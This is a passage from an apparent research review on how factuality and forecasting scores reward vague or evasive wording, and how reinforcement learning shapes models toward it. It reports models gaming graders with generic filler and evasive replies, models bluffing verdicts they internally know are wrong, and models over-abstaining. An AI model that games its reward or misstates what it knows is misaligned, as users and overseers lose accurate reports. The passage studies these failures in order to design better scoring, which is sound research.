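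With K set at 10, the expected counts give the specific answer an F1 of 0.77 and the answer with four filtered claims an F1 of 0.71, so vagueness no longer raises the score. With K set at 6, the scores are 0.87 and 0.95, so the vaguer answer scores higher again. Researchers usually set K to the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that changing which models were compared could shift the F1 of identical answers by more than 0.1.

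F1 favors generic truths at any value of K. In the example, they produce more supported claims than the specific answer (9.66 versus 7.7) and have higher precision. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports the number of supported claims instead of recall and adds a separate helpfulness test to catch answers that are correct but irrelevant.

Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the long answers that models gave to their prompts. When they stopped giving credit for these claims, the precision of an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B fell from 35% to 28% on biographies and from 62% to 49% on general factual requests. These drops are probably too large, because human reviewers agreed with only 55% of the automatic judge's decisions that a claim was irrelevant.

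Generic truths have another advantage when the checker is imperfect. In the same study, two reviewers labeled 300 claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. Where the reviewers agreed, they confirmed 97% of the checker's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. Many true claims therefore count as errors because the search finds no support for them. This is presumably more likely for an obscure date than for the fact that Chicago is a large city.

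### Answers with nothing to check

Whole answers can also be left out of the score. Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with five published methods for improving factuality. After training with one of these, FAITH, the model answered general requests so briefly that most answers contained no claims. Its precision is 10% if those answers count as zero, but 78% if they are left out, which is higher than the original model's 62%. The 10% and 78% figures together imply that only about one answer in eight contained anything to check.

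Leaving out refusals can have the same effect. On 1,000 short factual questions, the original model declined 812 and got 34 of the other 188 right, an accuracy of 18%. After training with another method, FLAME, it declined 851 and got 32 of the other 149 right. Its accuracy on attempted questions rose to 21%, although it gave two fewer correct answers.

Refusals are easy to count, so a report can show their number beside the accuracy. Vague sentences are harder to count because they look like part of an answer. A reader can usually work out the number of refusals from a results table, but not how many sentences a filter removed.

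### Forecasts that escape

The same arithmetic applies to forecasts. Suppose an agent makes five forecasts at 90% and five at 50%, all perfectly calibrated. The expected Brier loss is 0.09 for each 90% forecast and 0.25 for each 50% forecast, so the average is 0.17. If the agent words the five 50% forecasts too vaguely to resolve, its average falls to 0.09. If it replaces them with 99% forecasts about near-certain events, the average falls to 0.05.

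The agent is perfectly calibrated in all three cases, so a calibration test wouldn't detect the change. But a user deciding whether to prepare for a delay has lost half the forecasts, including all the ones about events that could easily go either way.

Unscored statements can also hide overconfidence. If the agent had said 80% for the five events with a 50% chance, its expected loss would have been 0.34 on each of them and about 0.22 on average across all the events. When those five go unscored, the average is again 0.09, and the agent looks perfectly calibrated.

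This doesn't contradict the proof that the Brier score rewards honesty. Let sᵢ be 1 if claim i gets a score and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is pᵢ and the agent states qᵢ, then

expected average loss = Σ sᵢ[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + (qᵢ − pᵢ)²] / Σ sᵢ

Under a proper scoring rule, stating the true probability is still the best strategy for any claim that gets scored. But the agent's wording also affects whether a claim is scored (sᵢ = 1), and the rule gives the agent no incentive to keep its claims scorable. Even if every stated probability is honest, the average loss falls whenever a claim with an above-average loss goes unscored.

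### Why people speak vaguely

Avoiding a bad score is only one possible reason for vagueness, and in people it may not be the main one. The economist Barton Lipman first wrote *Why is Language Vague?* (Lipman, 2025) in 1999, and its original abstract was "I don't know." He asks why everyday language contains so many words like "tall" when people could agree that it means above 6 feet 2 inches.

Lipman imagines a speaker who observes something, such as a person's height, and sends a listener one of a limited number of messages. The listener acts on the message, and both want the same outcome. In a precise language, each message stands for a definite set of heights, while in a vague one, the speaker sometimes calls people of a given height "tall" and sometimes doesn't. Using the vague language amounts to switching at random between several precise ones, which on average can't do better than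 always using the best of them.

In one of his examples, the listener has to pick Mr. X out of three people at an airport, and can see only who is taller than whom. The speaker knows Mr. X's height but has only two words. The best plan is to use one word for people above the median height and the other for people below it. The listener then approaches the tallest or the shortest person, depending on the word, and is right 58% of the time. Suppose the speaker instead says "tall" more often the taller Mr. X is, so that someone taller than 70% of people is called "tall" 70% of the time. The listener is right only 50% of the time.

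"Above six feet" is less informative than an exact height, but Lipman doesn't call it vague, because it is clear which people it covers. In this sense, a coarse claim with clear boundaries is precise. His result is therefore a reason to define when autumn begins, but not a reason to prefer an exact date to "sometime in autumn".

Lipman considers several defenses of vagueness. One defense is that a speaker may not know someone's exact height, but the speaker could still use each word for a definite range of beliefs about it. Another is that "tall" has to mean something different for a newborn and a basketball player, but each could have its own cutoff. Lipman still thinks vagueness is useful, and concludes that the standard models are missing something. People may not have precise beliefs to report. They also write contracts that require "appropriate care" because they can't list every situation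 that might arise.

Vague wording alone is therefore poor evidence that an agent's report is evasive. An agent that calls a migration "largely complete" may be using words as cooperative people do every day. Lipman deliberately leaves out speakers who have something to hide.

### When someone is checking

*What happens in vagueness* (2025) studied speakers of that kind in a laboratory game. One player, the schemer, could work with an accomplice to take money from a third player. Sometimes another player, the cop, was watching. In the first experiment, schemers were more likely to choose the message "Some things are better left unsaid" when the cop was watching. In the second, they wrote their own messages, which were also vaguer when the cop was watching. Accomplices usually understood and went along.

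The experiment is useful because the researchers varied whether someone was checking, which showed that checking itself changed the wording. But the players were proposing something illicit and had an ally who could guess what they meant. An agent's user is usually both the audience and the checker, and may be unable to guess what "largely complete" leaves out.

Pundits have to impress their audience without giving it anything to check. According to Tetlock, they do this by describing vivid scenarios with vague qualifiers and leaving out the conditions, time frame and likelihood. The audience then remembers a bolder prediction than the pundit made. Tetlock adds that this may be rational, since the world is full of surprises and pundits need to stay credible with people who share their beliefs. Forecasting tournaments prevent this vagueness by requiring a probability for a well-defined outcome.

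*Strategic Ambiguity in the Social Sciences* (Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Smaldino, 2023) describes two ways an ambiguous theory can appear to have more support than it does. Once the results are known, a claim can be widened to cover results that were originally outside it, which is called theory stretching, or narrowed to the version that the results support, which is called post-hoc precision.

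For example, a researcher might claim that people act more impulsively in neighborhoods with "variable" resources. The word could mean that resources change over time or that they differ from block to block. Suppose each version independently has a 50% chance of finding support. A researcher who commits to one version succeeds half the time, while one who chooses after seeing the results succeeds 75% of the time.

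Reviewers can make this worse by penalizing precision. They can criticize a grant proposal's sample as too small if it states the size, while a proposal that gives no number may escape that criticism. Frankenhuis and colleagues call this "rewarding ambiguity and penalizing precision". They argue mainly from examples and incentives, and call for research on how common these practices are.

They also defend some ambiguity. Researchers exploring a new subject may not yet know which distinctions matter, and an early definition could send everyone in the wrong direction. They advise being open about what remains unclear. An agent could likewise write, "I haven't decided whether to measure completion by tables or by rows," which is more useful than "largely complete" even though it makes no forecast.

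### Where the comparison with models holds

The closest parallel is with the scientists, because vague theories can spread among them without anyone intending it. If journals and hiring committees favor researchers whose theories the evidence always seems to support, researchers with vaguer theories will tend to do better, even if everyone is sincere. Training can likewise make an AI agent's answers vaguer if graders give vaguer answers higher scores.

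A developer can select for vagueness even without a flawed training reward. Suppose the developer trains several versions of a model and releases the one with the highest factual precision. If the versions have equal knowledge but one is vaguer, and the fact-checker discards vague statements, the developer will tend to choose the vaguer one.

Lipman's assumption of shared interests also fails in this setting. Even if the model wants nothing, the scoring method creates a conflict between the agent's score and the user's interests. A user who asks whether a migration will finish on time benefits from an honest estimate of 50%, but a score that counts only resolvable claims improves if the agent says something vague instead.

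The comparison is weaker for the effect of being watched. The schemers changed their wording when a cop was present, but a model that became vague through training may stay vague even in conversations that nobody checks. An experiment that only told the model whether someone would check its answer could therefore find no effect, even if checking during training had caused the vagueness. To detect such an effect, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with graders that treat vague statements differently, and compare how the models write.

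## Whether training pushes models toward vague wording

Training on a score that ignores vague statements could make a model vaguer, but it could also teach the model to recall facts better or to drop claims it would probably get wrong. To show that training has made a model vaguer than it needs to be, researchers must find that its answers contain less checkable detail after training than before, and that it can still supply the missing detail when asked directly.

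Suppose a model's biography of the chemist William Crookes contains six correct details and four wrong ones. After training, it contains only four of the correct details. The four wrong details are no loss, but two correct ones are also missing. A researcher then asks about each missing detail, such as the year Crookes died, and tells the model it must answer. If the model gives the two missing correct details, it still has the knowledge but no longer includes it unprompted. If it gets them wrong, it may have lost the knowledge.

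An answer can lack detail in several ways, and training may encourage some more than others. The examples below all respond to the question "In what year did Crookes die?"

| Kind of answer | Example | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generic | "Crookes was an English chemist" | The statement is true and checkable, but tells the user little |
| Evasive | "Crookes was active in the mid-19th century" | The answer avoids the year that the user asked for |
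| Hedged | "Crookes probably died in 1919" | The year is there, but without full commitment or a probability |
| Unfalsifiable | "Some sources may give other years" | No evidence could count against the statement |

The categories overlap, since a model can use generic statements to evade a question.

### Two rewards for accuracy

The most informative experiment so far is in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025). Chen, Asai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight reasoning model, on factual prompts from real conversations. They repeated the training with different rewards.

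One reward was a continuous score for the answer's factual precision, as measured by a fact-checker called VeriScore. Another was binary. A larger model compared the whole answer with passages from web pages, and the answer earned 1 if it contradicted none of them and 0 otherwise. Under the model's instructions, neither omissions nor information absent from the passages counted as errors. A third reward, used for comparison, was a model's rating of the answer's general quality.

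| Reward | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| General quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Continuous | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All or nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

AlpacaEval measures how often a language-model judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model, correcting for length. Training with the continuous reward cut errors by a third, but the judge preferred the model's answers much less often, even though the researchers stopped that training after 1,000 steps, half the usual number, to limit the damage.

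Chen and colleagues report that the model exploited the continuous reward by adding true but irrelevant information and by replacing details with high-level statements that were trivially true. The 2026 conference version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* likewise describes "fewer or more generic claims". But some of the evidence for generic wording consists of examples of the models' answers, and the researchers call the text in one of these only "slightly high-level". The AlpacaEval result is quantitative, but irrelevant material or a worse style could also have lowered it.

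Padding an answer with generic truths can raise the continuous reward but not the all-or-nothing reward, which helps to explain the difference. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and five are wrong. Adding ten generic truths raises the continuous reward from 50% to 75%, but the all-or-nothing reward stays at 0 as long as the answer contains any error that the judge can detect.

Leaving out doubtful claims raises the expected reward under both the continuous and the all-or-nothing reward, but more under the all-or-nothing one. If an answer has nine claims that each have a 95% chance of being right and one with a 50% chance, dropping the doubtful claim raises the expected continuous reward from 0.905 to 0.95, but doubles the chance that the whole answer is right, from 32% to 63%.

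After training on the all-or-nothing reward, the model's biographies averaged 13.6 claims, down from 30.0, but the average number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Almost all the dropped claims were wrong, so the biographies became shorter without becoming less informative.

This good result also depended on a penalty for drifting from the original model. When the penalty was weak, the model exploited the all-or-nothing reward too, by writing answers so short that they had almost nothing to get wrong. Tripling the penalty prevented this. How strong the penalty needs to be is unclear, because the paper gives the same value, 0.001, for the run that failed and for its main run on Qwen3-8B.

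The conference version includes a proof that the all-or-nothing method makes answers with errors less likely and keeps error-free answers in the same proportions to one another. The method could still shift a model toward vagueness, because vague answers are more likely to be error-free. Suppose 80% of the original model's answers are detailed and 20% are vague, and that 25% of the detailed answers and 90% of the vague ones are error-free. If training removes every answer with an error and keeps the rest in proportion, 20 detailed answers and 18 vague ones remain out of every 100, so the vague share rises from 20% to 47%.

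Chen and colleagues also tried three rewards between the two extremes. Turning the VeriScore result into a pass or fail at 50% still made the answers less useful. When the reward counted only contradicted claims as errors, the model wrote less relevant statements. When the judge rated the whole answer from 0 to 10, the model learned the judge's stylistic preferences. The version that worked combined a pass-or-fail reward with a search for contradictions and judged the answer as a whole.

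### Whether the models still knew the answers

Chen and colleagues gave the trained models two sets of short questions, once with permission to say "I don't know" and once with instructions to make a best guess. PopQA asks about people, places and works of varying fame, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers. When the models had to answer, their accuracy was almost the same as before training:

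| Reward | PopQA, forced to answer | GPQA, forced to answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 20.2% | 48.2% |
| Continuous | 19.6% | 47.7% |
| All or nothing | 20.6% | 48.8% |

The model trained on the continuous reward had therefore lost little knowledge. This is close to the second finding needed to test for learned vagueness, but the questions did not cover the details missing from its long answers. The model could have kept its general knowledge and still not have known the specific facts it replaced with generic statements.

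The all-or-nothing model rarely declined questions that it could have answered correctly. When allowed to abstain on PopQA, it declined 55.2% of the questions, got 26.8% wrong and got 18.0% right. When it had to answer every question, it got 20.6% right. If its other answers stayed the same, it answered only about 5% of the previously declined questions correctly. The equivalent figure on GPQA is about 17%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

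Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, repeated the training with both rewards and measured the F1 score of the answers. On Qwen3-8B, neither reward changed the score by more than half a point. On Llama 3.1 8B, both raised it by more than six points, from 61.5 to about 68. The two rewards gave such similar results that the harm from the continuous reward doesn't show up in the scores, perhaps because F1 gives generic truths full credit. A different kind of training, which taught the models to abstain, cut Qwen3-8B's score from 65.6 to 30.2.

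### More claims, but less relevant ones

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* offers a more detailed test of what happens when a reward leaves something out. Its researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on a reward with up to three parts. If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports F of them, the reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·(1 if a judge prefers the answer, otherwise 0)

The first part rewards accuracy, the second detail, and the third relevance and general quality. The researchers varied the weights λ and μ and averaged the results over six sets of prompts. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

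| What the reward included | Supported share | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

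*Learning to Reason for Factuality* warns that a reward for accuracy alone leads to shorter, less detailed answers. In this experiment, however, the number of supported claims went up. One reason may be that the researchers added 1 to the denominator in the first part of the reward to avoid dividing by zero. An answer whose only claim is correct gets just 0.5 from that part, while an answer with 19 claims, all correct, gets 0.95. Even the reward for accuracy alone therefore favored longer answers.

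Adding a reward for detail gave the most accurate answers and the least popular ones. The researchers found that the model had inflated both accuracy and detail by adding general statements that were checkable but less relevant to the question, and that the user didn't need. This doesn't meet the definition of learned vagueness, which requires checkable detail to fall. Including relevance in the reward largely solved the problem, until the researchers increased the weight on detail.

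Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce this training in October 2026. They found that the reward rises with the number of "filler" claims, which are true but don't address the prompt. A model could therefore gain by adding filler, but this doesn't show that training made it do so, because filler was already common in the original model. When the researchers removed irrelevant claims from the biographies, the number of supported claims fell by 12% for the original model and 11% for the trained one. On general factual requests, it fell by 20% for the original model and 25% for the trained one.

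The reproduction is only weak evidence that the training is harmless, though. It used a tenth as much training as the original, and the reward stayed flat throughout, so the model can't have learned to earn more reward by adding filler. Together, the two studies make it likely that enough training on such a reward adds generic material, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

### Evasive replies

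In an early experiment for *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a model had to say who Leon Wildes was. Wildes was the lawyer who fought John Lennon's deportation from the United States. The model called him an immigration attorney, said that "specific details about his work are not readily available", then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well on both accuracy and detail. Asking the model to name Wildes's most famous client would have helped show whether it had left out details it could have given or had none to give.

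Ignorance is a less likely explanation in *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), because the model writing the answers was given the relevant passages. To improve a detector of false answers, the researchers trained this model, the generator, to write false answers about the passages and rewarded it when the detector missed them. At first the generator gave true answers, which the detector rightly didn't flag. The researchers therefore required each answer either to leave out the correct answer or to mention a name or other entity that wasn't in the question or the passages.

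The generator then learned to write trivial replies or refuse to answer. These replies left out the correct answer, as required, and contained nothing false for the detector to find. The sentence about Crookes being active in the mid-19th century comes from the researchers' instructions for catching such replies. The generator lost a point for each reply that was caught.

Yang and colleagues also trained a generator without this penalty and checked ten of its answers by hand. Seven were actually false, compared with nine out of ten with the penalty. These samples are too small to show how common the evasive replies were. The generator was also told to write false answers, unlike a model trying to help a user. But the experiment shows that reinforcement learning can produce evasive wording without anyone suggesting it, if the grader can't penalize it.

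### Hedged and unfalsifiable wording

The evidence is weaker for hedges. Chen and colleagues report that their trained models acknowledged uncertainty about particular people or facts in long answers, but they don't give a count. Luo and colleagues deliberately trained models to be more cautious. They had GPT-5 rewrite answers to omit or soften claims based on unreliable reasoning, then trained models on the results. Qwen3-8B's F1 score rose from 65.6 to 69.1, but that score doesn't separate the effect of hedging from the effect of leaving claims out.

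Researchers could measure this directly by giving the same prompts to versions of a model saved before, during and after training, and counting the hedges in each version's answers. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) applies this method to words such as "wait", which reasoning models often write when they reconsider. Such words are a poor substitute for hedges in the final answer, because a model may write "wait", recheck a calculation and then state the result without hedging.

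Counting hedges also wouldn't be enough to show that training makes models vaguer. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) points out that work on hedging hasn't distinguished performed hesitancy from real expressions of uncertainty. If hedges became more frequent during training, researchers would still have to check whether hedged claims were wrong more often than unhedged ones, because that would mean the model had become more informative rather than vaguer.

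None of these experiments counted unfalsifiable claims separately. The all-or-nothing reward seems likely to encourage them, because no web page can contradict a sentence such as "some sources may give other years". The continuous reward might encourage them less, since a fact-checker that extracts only verifiable claims should ignore such a sentence. Generic and evasive answers have appeared in training, but a rise in unfalsifiable claims is only a prediction based on how the rewards work.

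### Pressure toward overconfidence

Other common rewards push in the opposite direction. Right-or-wrong grading, for instance, encourages guessing. Suppose a model answers a hard question eight times during training, saying "I don't know" seven times and making one lucky guess. Only the guess scores above average, so training makes guessing more likely.

Amatya and colleagues' results show that training can greatly reduce abstention even when that isn't the aim. The original Llama 3.1 8B declined most of their 1,000 short factual questions and got 154 wrong. After training with FAITH, a method meant to reward appropriate refusals, the model declined none and got 951 wrong. This is probably because FAITH's first stage trains the model on short correct answers, which gives it many examples of answering. The reproduction of the training from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* had a smaller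 effect of the same kind, and the model declined 414 questions and got 534 wrong.

Developers also train models on judgments of overall quality. If the people or models making these judgments prefer answers that sound confident and complete, training will remove hedges and add claims. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this when training with their general quality reward raised the share of wrong claims in long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, the judge gave more weight to thorough coverage, and correcting a factual error raised its rating by only 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 10.

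### When bluffing pays

The two pressures share a structure, which *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) uses to predict what a model will learn. Its main example is a model that has to decide whether a program has a bug. A "buggy" answer must include an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm, but tests can't prove a "correct" answer right. A grader that rewards "correct" whenever its tests find no problem will therefore also reward it for programs whose bugs the tests miss.

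Suppose "correct" always pays b, and "buggy" pays r if the model's example works, which happens with probability p. In a group of n answers about a buggy program, of which k are bluffs, the average expected reward is [kb + (n − k)pr]/n. A bluff differs from this average by

b − [kb + (n − k)pr]/n = (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

Bluffing therefore becomes more common if b is greater than pr and less common if b is smaller, whatever the mix of answers in the group. One model in the study found a working example 73.5% of the time. For that model, if "correct" is worth 1 point, a working example has to be worth at least 1.36 points for honesty to score as well as bluffing on average.

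Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on small models in seven sets of experiments covering programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics. They count a run as collapsed if, at the end, the model gives the honest verdict at most 20% of the time. No run collapsed when pr exceeded b, but runs usually collapsed when pr was well below b.

A model just below the break-even point can still recover by getting better at the task. On logic puzzles with pr at 95% of b, four models first drifted toward bluffing, then returned to giving honest verdicts 68–85% of the time. Four others trained under a lottery that rewarded "honest" answers at random, with the same average reward at the start, and all four collapsed into bluffing. Better arguments earned no extra reward under the lottery, so bluffing still earned more on average.

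The simple comparison also leaves out correct programs. Training on these rightly encourages the answer "correct", but it also makes the model more likely to give that answer for buggy programs. With pr at 1.25 times b, a code model called only 26% of buggy programs buggy after ten training steps. With training on buggy programs alone, the figure was 92%, but by step 30 the model no longer called any correct program correct. Rewarding bug-finding too heavily can also make the model misjudge correct programs. When pr was three times b, the share of correct programs that the same model recognized fell from 80% to 45%.

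The researchers suggest giving a large reward for honest answers at first and reducing it once the model has improved. On the harder logic puzzles, models trained this way remained honest at least 67% of the time. Models given the smaller reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%, then ended between 20% and 47%.

The models bluffed even though they had the information to tell whether a conclusion followed from the rules. Before training the model, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to its internal activity on the easier puzzles to detect whether the conclusion followed. They then applied the classifier unchanged to ten collapsed models. It still separated puzzles where the conclusion followed from those where it didn't, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, although the models now gave almost the same verdict on both.

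"This program is correct" is a definite claim, but the formula also applies when the safe answer is "I don't know". In the mathematics experiment, a right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost a fixed number of points. The model was right about 70% of the time when it answered. It kept answering when the penalty was about 3 points, but almost completely stopped when the penalty was about 9, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 90%. An ideal agent would still have answered the problems on which it was more than 90% sure. Many of the model's "I don't know" answers were probably false, because it had been solving most of these problems before training.

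Amatya and colleagues saw a similar collapse with KnowRL, a method that awards 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the chance c of being right satisfies 2c − (1 − c) > 1, or c > 2/3. Models trained with the published learning rate, or without an initial stage of supervised training, ended up refusing almost everything.

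Bottman and Oblomkov didn't test vague wording, but the comparison suggests when a model would learn to use it. If a grader gives 0.8 points to a vague sentence and 1 point to a specific claim that turns out to be right, training should favor the vague sentence whenever the specific claim has less than an 80% chance of being right. If the grader gives the vague sentence 0 points, even a wild guess scores higher on average.

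### Training forecasters

Both problems are easier to avoid if the model has to give a probability for a clearly defined event. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions from the news. They removed questions with ambiguous resolutions and required a probability in every answer, so the model couldn't make the event vague or replace the probability with a word such as "likely".

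The researchers compared five rewards, each based on a different proper scoring rule. All five reward honesty, but they penalize errors differently across the probability scale. For example, Beta(2,8) gives more weight to low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to those near 50%. The table shows the results on 965 new questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

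| Scoring rule used in training | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All five rewards improved the forecasts. Training improved both calibration and discrimination, so the models didn't simply learn to give the same safe answer every time. About 28.5% of the events happened, and a forecaster who always said 28.5% would have had a Brier score of 0.204 and an AUROC of only 0.5.

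Beta(8,8) improved calibration much less than the others, so a reward can be proper and still be less effective at training a model to state accurate probabilities. The smaller differences are less certain, because the main comparison trained only one model with each rule. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the Brier and logarithmic training with three random starting points, small differences in overall accuracy depended on the starting point. The two rewards differed more consistently in how they improved forecasts. The Brier reward mainly helped the model use relevant information, while the logarithmic reward did more to reduce random variation between the model's forecasts.

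## Scoring rules that make vagueness cost something

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty in the claims it scores, but it doesn't penalize claims too vague to score. Researchers have proposed several ways to penalize them. Each works for some kinds of claim, but an agent can get around any of them.

### A default loss for unresolvable claims

Suppose a user asks an agent for the probability that all 200 tables will match by 17:00 UTC on Friday. If the reply is too vague to resolve, the scorer can enter a default Brier loss of 0.25, as if the agent had said 50%. An agent that believes the true chance is p expects to lose p(1 − p) by stating it, so dodging the question costs the agent

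0.25 − p(1 − p) = (p − 0.5)²

This is never negative, so dodging a fixed yes-or-no question never improves an agent's expected score. For an agent with grounds for 90%, being vague worsens the expected score by 0.16. The loss is only 0.01 at 60% and zero at 50%. The incentive to be clear is therefore weakest on the hardest questions, and a scorer who wants agents to say "50%" openly needs to set the default score for vague answers slightly above 0.25.

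*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes a competition that used a similar rule for missing forecasts. A system that submitted nothing on a question received the score for giving every possible answer the same probability. With C possible answers, that loss is (C − 1)/C on a scale from 0 to 2, or 0.5 for a yes-or-no question and 0.8 for a question with five answers. The yes-or-no loss equals 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1.

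The default removes a calibrated agent's gain from wording difficult forecasts vaguely. In the earlier example of five calibrated forecasts at 90% and five at 50%, wording the 50% forecasts vaguely cut the average loss from 0.17 to 0.09. With the default, the average stays at 0.17. An overconfident agent can still gain from vagueness. If it would otherwise have said 80% for the five even chances, vague wording improves its average from about 0.22 to 0.17, but saying 50% would improve it just as much.

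Scorers could instead force a yes or no on every vague claim, but this would discourage honest forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that scoring rules stop being strictly proper when some resolutions are wrong or ambiguous. If the resolver gets one verdict in ten wrong at random, an agent that is 95% sure of an event does best by stating 86%, because that is the chance that the resolver will say yes.

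The default should apply only when a claim's wording makes it impossible to score. If a crash destroys the log that would have settled a clear claim, annulment is fairer. Otherwise agents would learn to avoid useful claims whose evidence might disappear.

### When the agent chooses the questions

In most work reports, the agent chooses what to make claims about, and nobody can penalize it for a question it never raised. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a forecaster with an average loss of p(1 − p) should skip every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p, even if the forecaster knows that probability exactly. For example, an agent with an average loss of 0.09 should expect to worsen its average by forecasting any question whose probability is between 10% and 90%. If it states a probability between 30% and 70%, its average gets worse whatever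 happens, because even the better outcome adds a loss above 0.09 (0.3²).

An agent can also dilute the default penalties for vague claims by adding easy forecasts. Suppose it makes five forecasts at 90% and five vague claims, for an average score of 0.17. If it adds 90 forecasts of 99% about near-certain events, the average falls to 0.026, although the five vague claims are still useless.

*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) adjusts for easy questions by comparing each forecaster with others who answered the same question. It subtracts the average loss on that question from the forecaster's loss, then divides by the spread of losses. Predicting near-certain events then gives little advantage, because everyone does well on them. An agent usually can't be scored this way, because no one else is forecasting whether a particular user's migration will finish on Friday.

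The user can restore the guarantee by setting the questions. If every migration report must give a probability that all row counts match, the scorer can treat a missing or vague answer as an evasion. The average score still depends on the mix of questions, though. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a test in which half the questions are coin tosses and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the tosses has an average loss of 0.125. Another who knows only the base rate of the rare events, but cuts the loss on the tosses from 0.25 to 0.15, has an average loss of about 0.10 and looks better.

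### Stating the price of an error

For questions such as "In what year did Crookes die?", graders usually mark an answer right or wrong without asking for a probability. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error, so that answering beats abstaining only when the chance of being right is above the stated threshold t. At a threshold of 75%, an error loses 3 points, so an agent with an 80% chance of being right would gain 0.2 points on average by answering, and one with a 70% chance would lose 0.2.

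Exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have often penalized wrong answers, but most AI benchmarks have not. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual knowledge, is an exception because its main index scores wrong answers lower than abstentions.

The prompt states the threshold so that the agent can adjust its caution to the penalty. If the penalty were hidden, a less cautious model would score best when the penalty was mild, and a more cautious one when it was harsh. With the threshold stated, a single model can do best at every setting.

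Kalai and colleagues developed the idea in a 2026 article in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They call a question "open rubric" if the test-taker can tell how the grader will score errors and abstentions. They also restate the penalty as a reward for abstaining, where a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns t and an error earns 0. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the original rule, so the incentives are the same.

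Four models answered 4,326 short factual questions, with and without a simple check against false answers. For the check, a model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. Each cell below shows the average score without the check, then with it.

| Model | Errors cost nothing, rule not stated | Errors cost 1 point, rule not stated | Errors cost 1 point, rule stated |
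| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy, in the first column of scores, would reject the check. But when each error loses a point, the check improves every model's score, whether or not the prompt states the scoring rule. Even without the check, stating the rule raised the models' scores by 0.03 to 0.20. All four models, which date from 2025, still answered too often. When the stated penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, their scores without the check were negative, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

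Other models also follow thresholds imperfectly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B abstained more as the threshold rose, but gave its confidence too little weight. A one-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) compared models' decisions with their stated confidence. Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 appeared to follow the rule, but they almost always stated a confidence above the threshold and almost always answered. An evaluator who tried only one threshold could mistake this for compliance.

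### What a half-answer should earn

Suppose a model is asked for a date and replies "Sometime in autumn" when the right answer is September 30. The reply is true but incomplete, so it isn't a full answer, an error or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that these three categories are incomplete, and leave open how to score hedges and missing details.

Giving full credit for a correct season when the question asks for a day would encourage empty answers, since "on some day of the year" would always earn a point. But if a correct season scored the same as "I don't know", an agent unsure of the day would have no reason to mention the season.

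The grader can avoid both problems by announcing a smaller reward for naming the season while keeping the full penalty if the season is wrong. Suppose a wrong answer loses 1 point, the exact day earns 1 and the season earns 0.4. An agent that is 60% sure of the day and 95% sure of the season expects 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2 points, from naming the day and 0.95 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 0.33 points, from naming the season.

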